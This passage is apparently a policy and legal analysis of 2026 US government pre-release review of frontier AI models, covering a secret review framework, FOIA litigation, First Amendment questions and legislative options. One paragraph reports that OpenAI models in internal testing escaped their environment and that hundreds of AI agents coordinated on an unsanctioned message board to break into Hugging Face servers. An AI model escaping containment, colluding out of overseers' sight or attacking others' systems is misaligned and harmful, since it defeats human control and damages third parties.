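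People can't read weights, but that doesn't settle whether publishing them is speech, since a ban on sharing a song would restrict speech even though nobody reads the numbers in a music file. Weights still look more like a tool than a recording. A music file always plays the same song, while weights contain no particular message until someone asks a question, and the same file can produce a poem or an attack on a power station. A court could reasonably treat publication as partly expressive, because researchers share weights to show one another what they have made, and then apply the intermediate scrutiny that courts have used for code. A licence requirement limited to models that tests show to be seriously dangerous would have a good chance of surviving that scrutiny, but one that covered every large model or depended on a model's political opinions would not.

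In *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, Vagle (2026) says it is unclear whether weights are speech and would build First Amendment protections into any licensing system regardless. This is sensible, because a system that assumes weights aren't speech could fail if a court ruled otherwise.

The Supreme Court set out such protections in *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), a film censorship case. It required a censor to decide quickly, to go to court to stop a film, and to prove there that the film was unprotected. The Court later held that content-neutral permit systems need fewer safeguards, but still need clear standards and a way to challenge a refusal in court. If the *Freedman* rules applied to weights, a developer could publish after a short deadline unless the government had persuaded a judge to block the release.

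Recent federal practice would be a poor model for such a system, because the June 2026 order relies on a classified test and the export control letter to Anthropic set no time limit.

A licence would also bind only developers within reach of American law, and Moonshot can publish from Beijing. To keep its weights out of the United States, the government would have to stop Americans from receiving them. The Supreme Court held in *Lamont v. Postmaster General* (1965) that Americans have a right to receive even foreign communist propaganda. But in *TikTok v. Garland* (2025) it upheld a law that threatened a Chinese-owned app with a ban, mainly because of the data the app collected about its users. An open-weight model running on an American company's own servers need not send data to China, so a ban on it would be harder to defend than the TikTok ban.

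## The unpublished review framework and the response of courts and Congress

Officials began reviewing frontier models before they had finished the rules for doing so. In late June 2026, while agencies were still drafting the voluntary framework that President Trump's June 2 order called for, the White House asked OpenAI to hold back its next model, GPT-5.6. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) reports that the request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director and the Office of Science and Technology Policy, and describes it as the first time the government had asked an American developer to restrict a model before its launch. By then, export controls had kept Anthropic's Fable 5 off the market for two weeks.

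### The limited launch of GPT-5.6

On June 26 OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to a small group of customers. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, called this "bad news" and said the company had been planning an open launch, so the request changed what OpenAI did.

Accounts differ on who chose the customers. OpenAI wrote that the preview was for partners "whose participation has been shared with the government", which could mean that it picked them and then told officials. Roytburg and Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI agrees to stagger rollout of its most powerful model*, reported that the government had to clear each customer first. If OpenAI only had to tell officials, it would still have decided whom to serve.

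Government records support the second account. In October, officials listed 28 documents naming partners they had cleared for early access to a model. Nearly all were emails to AI labs, and the earliest dates from June 25, the day before OpenAI's launch. Some may concern Anthropic's Mythos 5, which the Commerce Department was then releasing to approved organisations. In either case, the government was deciding which customers a private company could supply.

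GPT-5.6 went on general sale on July 9, 13 days after the preview began. Altman said OpenAI had made many changes during a "collaborative back and forth" with officials including Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. According to Fortune (2026), OpenAI said it had received a green light from the government's leadership.

The practice continued after that launch. Google said on July 21 that it had given the government its 3.5 Flash Cyber model before release. The 28 documents span 12 weeks, an average of one every three days, and the last is dated September 17, ten weeks after GPT-5.6's general release. Officials were therefore still clearing partners well after they had finished the framework.

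### Seven pages

The framework is a seven-page document dated July 31, 2026. On August 3 a White House official said it was complete but wouldn't describe it. The official told Axios that some things may be unclassified, but that this "doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone" (*White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors*, 2026).

The next day officials went through it with staff from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia and other companies. Fortune (2026) reported that the companies present agreed to the arrangement. Axios had reported that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google commented on a draft, but Semafor reported that they had seen no details before the meeting. Both reports could be true if officials had shown the companies an early version but not the final one.

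Most of what outsiders know about the framework's contents comes from people briefed at the White House, whom Axios' *Scoop* (2026) cited anonymously. They said the framework covers closed models that have state-of-the-art capabilities and pose national security risks, but doesn't clearly define either condition. This may be broader than the June order, which based its threshold on hacking ability alone, so the framework could also cover a model that helps someone make a pathogen.

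The review framework excludes open models, the same gap as in the 2025 export control. Meta and Nvidia, which have both published models, can therefore release open models without review.

Reviewers would keep the models in high-security environments for up to 30 days, limit which employees could use them, and log everyone who did. The order left open whether reviewers would receive copies of the weights or only send questions to the developer's servers. The storage requirement suggests they would probably receive copies at least some of the time. Access limits and logs are sensible protections for a copy, but they belong near the bottom of RAND's scale, and logs are more useful for investigating a theft than for preventing it.

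Officials also encouraged companies to submit models close to their final form. These models have their safeguards in place, so testers can judge what the public will get. But early versions can be dangerous too, and a review that starts 30 days before release comes too late to address incidents during internal testing. In July, OpenAI models in internal testing escaped their test environment and broke into servers at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Protect Democracy's *Complaint* (2026) cites an investigation by two independent research groups, which found that about 1,200 AI agents had coordinated on an unsanctioned message board and some 700 had taken part in the attack.

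The White House told only participating companies, not allied governments, what the framework contains. Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) reported that it was unclear whether any foreign government could be a trusted partner, a question an industry source had raised in May.

### Less public testing

In June the *Wall Street Journal* reported that officials, including the national cyber director, Sean Cairncross, had told CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing body, to pause its public reports on models while agencies carried out the order. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*, citing the *Journal*, reports that CAISI would keep testing models internally. A White House spokeswoman said only that many agencies contribute to the president's AI agenda.

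Senator Ted Budd, a North Carolina Republican, asked the White House on June 30 to let CAISI resume publishing its research. He argued that outside researchers build on its findings, and that its reports on security flaws in DeepSeek's models help American businesses avoid unsafe Chinese ones (Senator Ted Budd's office's *Budd Calls for CAISI to Resume Publishing Research on Frontier AI Models* (2026)). Some findings still became public, including American testers' assessment in July of the hacking skills of Kimi K3, a Chinese model. Publishing findings on foreign models while keeping those on American ones private would make some sense, because a detailed report on an unreleased American model could help attackers. But it also means that the public learns less about American models, which are the ones Americans use most.

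### The records lawsuit

On August 7 Protect Democracy, a non-profit that opposes what it sees as authoritarian tendencies in American government, asked four agencies for the framework under the Freedom of Information Act (FOIA). Its *Freedom of Information Act Request for Records Relating to Federal Oversight* (2026) also sought the names of participating companies and the legal authority for the review. It made the same requests about GOLD EAGLE, the clearinghouse for software flaws that the government launched on July 14, and asked for the terms on which companies take part. The group sued on September 1, arguing that the records would lose their value within weeks because developers kept releasing new models.

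The group asked only for the procedure, which the June order does not classify. It did not ask for the classified benchmark or the threshold that makes a model a "covered frontier model".

The science office produced 132 pages in mid-September. Marcus (2026), in *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*, found that almost all of them were redacted. They showed little except that Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, and Ethan Klein, the chief technology officer, had taken part in the discussions. On September 15, the group narrowed its request to four categories in a joint filing with the government. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reports that the administration then refused, despite an agreement reached that month.

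On October 30 the cyber director's office withheld all 30 records, totalling 60 pages, that it had found for the four agencies. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026) summarises the letter and the accompanying index.

| Record | Pages | Grounds for withholding |
|---|---|---|
| The framework, July 31 | 7 | National security; another statute; internal deliberations and privilege |
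| A draft executive order on AI security, May 24 | 7 | Internal deliberations and privilege |
| 28 messages to AI labs naming cleared partners, June 25 to September 17 | 46 | National security; another statute; confidential business information |

The national security exemption covers only information that officials have properly classified. In August a White House official implied that the framework was unclassified. Officials also went through it with company staff, who would have needed clearances if it were classified. An agency may classify a document after someone requests it, but the standing executive order on secrecy requires a senior official to direct the classification of each document individually. The government would have to show a judge either that it followed this procedure or that the White House official misspoke.

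"Another statute" refers to the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, which exempts cyber threat indicators and defensive measures that companies share with the government from disclosure under the Freedom of Information Act. A list of security flaws would qualify, but a procedure written by officials or a list of customers would not clearly qualify.

The exemption for internal deliberations mainly protects advice given before a decision, but the framework was finished and the government had shown it to outsiders. The Supreme Court held in *NLRB v. Sears, Roebuck* (1975) that agencies can't use this exemption to hide the rules they actually apply. The government can respond that a voluntary framework isn't a rule, though it would have trouble arguing this if companies can't realistically decline. Officials also claimed the privilege for presidential communications, which can cover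 final documents. In 2013, however, a federal judge in Washington refused to apply that privilege to a presidential directive on foreign development that the White House had circulated widely.

The government has a stronger case for withholding the emails. Businesses normally keep customer lists private, and courts protect such information when a company gives it to the government in confidence. But the government itself decides which customers to clear, so a judge might order officials to release their criteria or the number of refusals while letting them withhold the names.

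The government cited the draft order as the record covering the legal authority for both the framework and GOLD EAGLE. Trump signed the final order nine days after the date on the draft, and the framework followed two months later. If four agencies searched properly and found nothing more recent, officials may never have written a separate legal justification for the review. The index also lists no terms of participation for GOLD EAGLE.

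Bot Mutiny found no court ruling on these grounds by November 6. Judges usually defer to officials on classification, so Protect Democracy might win its procedural argument and still receive a heavily redacted text.

### Whether the review is a licence

Lee (2026) published *The US now has a de facto model licensing system* three days after OpenAI's limited launch. He had wondered whether the government was singling out Anthropic, and took the request to OpenAI as proof that the government had a policy for the whole industry. Adam Conner made the fullest case for this view in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, written for the Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank. He argues that officials now set the standards a model must meet, choose who gets it early, and decide when the public may have it, although no single step created a licence.

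Conner concedes that another administration might also have acted against Mythos, and that doing so may have been legitimate. He objects to the lack of rules. Without them, officials could in theory make the Republican National Committee a trusted partner before an election and refuse the Democratic National Committee, or hold up one company's model while letting through one from a rival in which the president's family had invested. He offers no evidence that either has happened, though outsiders could not tell because the list of partners is secret.

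The administration says participation is voluntary, as the order states. The White House also said in a social media post, quoted by the law firm King & Spalding, that it was not conducting oversight of models because such "overreach" would chill free speech and innovation. It has said less about secrecy. The October letter says disclosure could gravely damage national security but doesn't explain how releasing seven pages of procedure would do so.

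A licence has two parts: a requirement to get permission before acting, and adverse consequences for acting without it. The Administrative Procedure Act, which governs how agencies make decisions, defines the first part broadly enough to include an "approval" or any "other form of permission". OpenAI waited for approval and received it. The second part is harder to establish, because no statute barred OpenAI from ignoring the request and there was no penalty for refusing.

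What OpenAI did have was Anthropic's example. On June 26 Fable 5 had been offline for two weeks with no end date, and Commerce could have sent OpenAI the same kind of letter that evening. Suppose that a limited preview loses a company 13 days of sales, a letter would close the model for *L* days, and every day is worth the same. Complying is then cheaper whenever the chance of a letter is above 13 ÷ *L*:

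If the closure lasts 18 days, as Fable's did: 13 ÷ 18 ≈ 72 percent

If the company fears 60 days: 13 ÷ 60 ≈ 22 percent

With hindsight, OpenAI might have done better to refuse unless it thought a letter was very likely. But nobody knew at the time how long Anthropic's closure would last, and a company that feared a two-month closure had good reason to comply even if it thought the threat was probably empty. The calculation also leaves out government contracts and the goodwill of officials, both of which Anthropic had lost after refusing the Pentagon.

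Some evidence supports calling the framework voluntary. Companies helped shape it, and developers sometimes stage launches without being asked, as Anthropic did with Mythos Preview. A lab worried about its own model may welcome the government's help. The government has not publicly punished anyone for declining a review under the August framework. "Voluntary" may be an accurate description for a small developer with few foreign customers and no federal contracts.

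The review is probably not voluntary for the leading labs. They could refuse, but they would risk the administration doing to them what it had just done to Anthropic. In some ways an informal request is worse for them than a formal licence, because it lacks the published criteria, reasoned decision and way to appeal that normally come with a licence.

The Supreme Court ruled on requests of this kind in *Bantam Books v. Sullivan* (1963). A Rhode Island commission had sent book distributors lists of titles it considered unsuitable for young people, thanked them in advance for cooperating, and mentioned that it could recommend prosecution. The commission had no power to ban anything, but the Court still struck down the practice because people don't lightly disregard officials' thinly veiled threats. That precedent would help a lab only if someone sued and the court treated releasing a model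 as speech, which is an unsettled question.

The labs are reluctant to sue a government they need. In remarks quoted in thezvi's *The Once And Future Fable #5*, former White House adviser Dean Ball said he expects courts to settle these disputes eventually, and asked who besides the labs would have standing to sue. One possibility was Legion LegalTech, the customer that sued over Fable, but it dropped its case when access returned. A business that lost 13 days of access to GPT-5.6 would have an even weaker claim, because its loss resulted from OpenAI's decision to comply rather than directly from government action.

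### Who benefits from secrecy

Parts of the framework, such as where reviewers keep copies of the weights, may deserve as much secrecy as the classified benchmark. That doesn't explain why the White House withheld the deadlines, the confidentiality terms or how officials choose partners. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations called the decision not to publish the framework "baffling" (Forlini, 2026, *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework*).

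More than 25 organisations from the left and right asked the White House in September to publish the framework. *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) reports their argument that secrecy entrenches the biggest labs, because officials had shown the text to selected companies and largely left out smaller and open-source developers. Forlini's sources said some smaller companies attended the August meeting, so the exclusion wasn't complete. But a start-up training a strong closed model is still at a disadvantage if it can't find out whether to expect a 30-day delay. Customers with early access also gain an advantage, because they can repair their systems or improve their products before competitors have seen the model.

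In mid-October, Conner (2026) was still asking in *The Many Open Questions* which models the framework covers, who has access to it, and whether it stops developers from sharing models with foreign governments.

### What Congress has done

Congress has mostly asked questions. Besides Budd's letter about CAISI, several senators wrote to ask the administration for information about the framework. Conner wants hearings, followed by a law that lets the president temporarily restrict a model, with mandatory disclosure, court review and possibly a congressional override vote. He cites two bills, the Frontier Act and the AI Kill Switch Act, as early attempts at parts of this.

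An older proposal, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, would require developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations to take part in a testing programme at the Department of Energy. Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced it in September 2025. Developers would have to hand over information on request, including the weights, but they wouldn't have to pass the tests to release a model. A developer that released a model without complying would owe at least $1 million a day, compared with a maximum fine of $10,000 under the Defense Production Act (DPA). The bill would also give the department copies of the most valuable weights in the country, which would then need protection at least as good as the labs' own.

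Lawmakers also have to decide who should do the testing. The Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets* proposes that Congress set each agency's role by statute and have CAISI lead the evaluations, because the June order gave the main jobs to intelligence and cyber-defense agencies. CAISI has the experience and the labs' trust, but the National Security Agency has the classified knowledge needed to judge a new method of attack. A sensible law would probably use both and make one of them accountable for the result.

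*Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan 2025) proposes regulating large AI developers instead of particular models or uses. This approach is better suited to protecting weights than any review tied to a release date, because how a company vets its staff and guards its servers doesn't change from one model to the next, and a duty on the company would also apply to models it never sells. However, a small company with an unusually efficient method could build something dangerous and fall outside the law.

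The September stopgap law extended the Defense Production Act (DPA) only to December 11, 2026. If Congress lets the DPA lapse, the president would lose the power to demand information from developers under section 705, which is the government's clearest legal basis for asking labs about their models. The president would also lose the power that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth threatened to use against Anthropic. Export controls, which make the government's informal requests hard to refuse, would survive because the 2018 act that authorizes them is permanent.

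The pending DPA Modernization Act would renew the Defense Production Act in narrower form. It would require a declared emergency for priority orders, which would have made Hegseth's threat harder to carry out. That requirement applies to Title I, so it wouldn't by itself prevent another compulsory survey of AI developers.

GOLD EAGLE also faces a deadline, the expiry of liability protections in the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015. Companies share software flaws with the government partly because of these protections, and a senior official said at GOLD EAGLE's launch that the effort would be "fundamentally challenged" without renewal. Protect Democracy's complaint describes two competing stopgap bills from August. The Senate's would have extended the protections to December 11, while the House's would have run to December 4 without extending them. The final law uses the Senate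 bill's date for the DPA, which suggests, but doesn't prove, that it also includes the Senate's extension of the liability protections.

### Comparing the designs

The proposals come down to four basic designs, which a law could combine.

| Design | What a developer must do | Who can hold back a release | What a judge can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntary testing | Nothing | Nobody, unless officials use some other power | Very little, because officials make no formal decision |
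| Mandatory reporting | Disclose plans, test results and security measures | Nobody | Enforce or narrow a demand for information |
| Licensing with court review | Get approval before release | The licensing agency, until it approves or loses in court | Overturn a refusal that the statute doesn't support |
| Emergency power with a time limit | Nothing until officials issue an order | A named official, for a fixed period | Decide whether the order may continue |

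Voluntary testing is quick to set up and easy to adjust, and it can find as much as compulsory testing as long as labs cooperate. Its weakness is that when a lab refuses, officials must either accept the refusal or use a law written for another purpose, as they did with Anthropic.

Mandatory reporting has the strongest legal basis of the four designs, at least while section 705 is in force, and is the only one that would routinely give officials information about how labs protect their weights. It can also cover models that a lab keeps for internal use. It wouldn't have stopped Fable 5's release, and it would give officials no new power to act if a report showed that a model was dangerous.

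A licensing system would let the government act, but every qualifying model would have to wait for approval, including the harmless majority. The agency would tend to be slow, because it would be blamed for disasters but not for delays. Congress would almost certainly have to create the system, since a court would expect clear statutory authority for so large a power. The system would also need short deadlines and quick court review to survive a First Amendment challenge. The agency could at least refuse to approve a model until the lab had secured its weights, which nothing in current law allows.

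An emergency power affects only the models that alarm someone. The temporary restraining order used in federal courts is a suitable template. A judge can issue one without hearing the other side, but it expires after 14 days unless the judge extends it, normally once and for no more than another 14. Under a statute built on that template, Lutnick's June 12 order would have expired on June 26 unless the government had shown a judge what Amazon's researchers found and why it mattered. Anthropic could have presented its tests showing that weaker models did the same. A judge would have ruled within weeks on the dispute over the bypass, which the two sides conducted through press statements.

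Such a power takes effect late, because officials have to learn about a danger before they can declare an emergency, and it can do nothing about weights that have already been stolen or that the developer has released. Mandatory reporting would remove much of the delay, because officials would learn of a worrying model while it was still in the lab. The developer would know that any order to hold the model back would expire on a set date and be subject to review by a judge.
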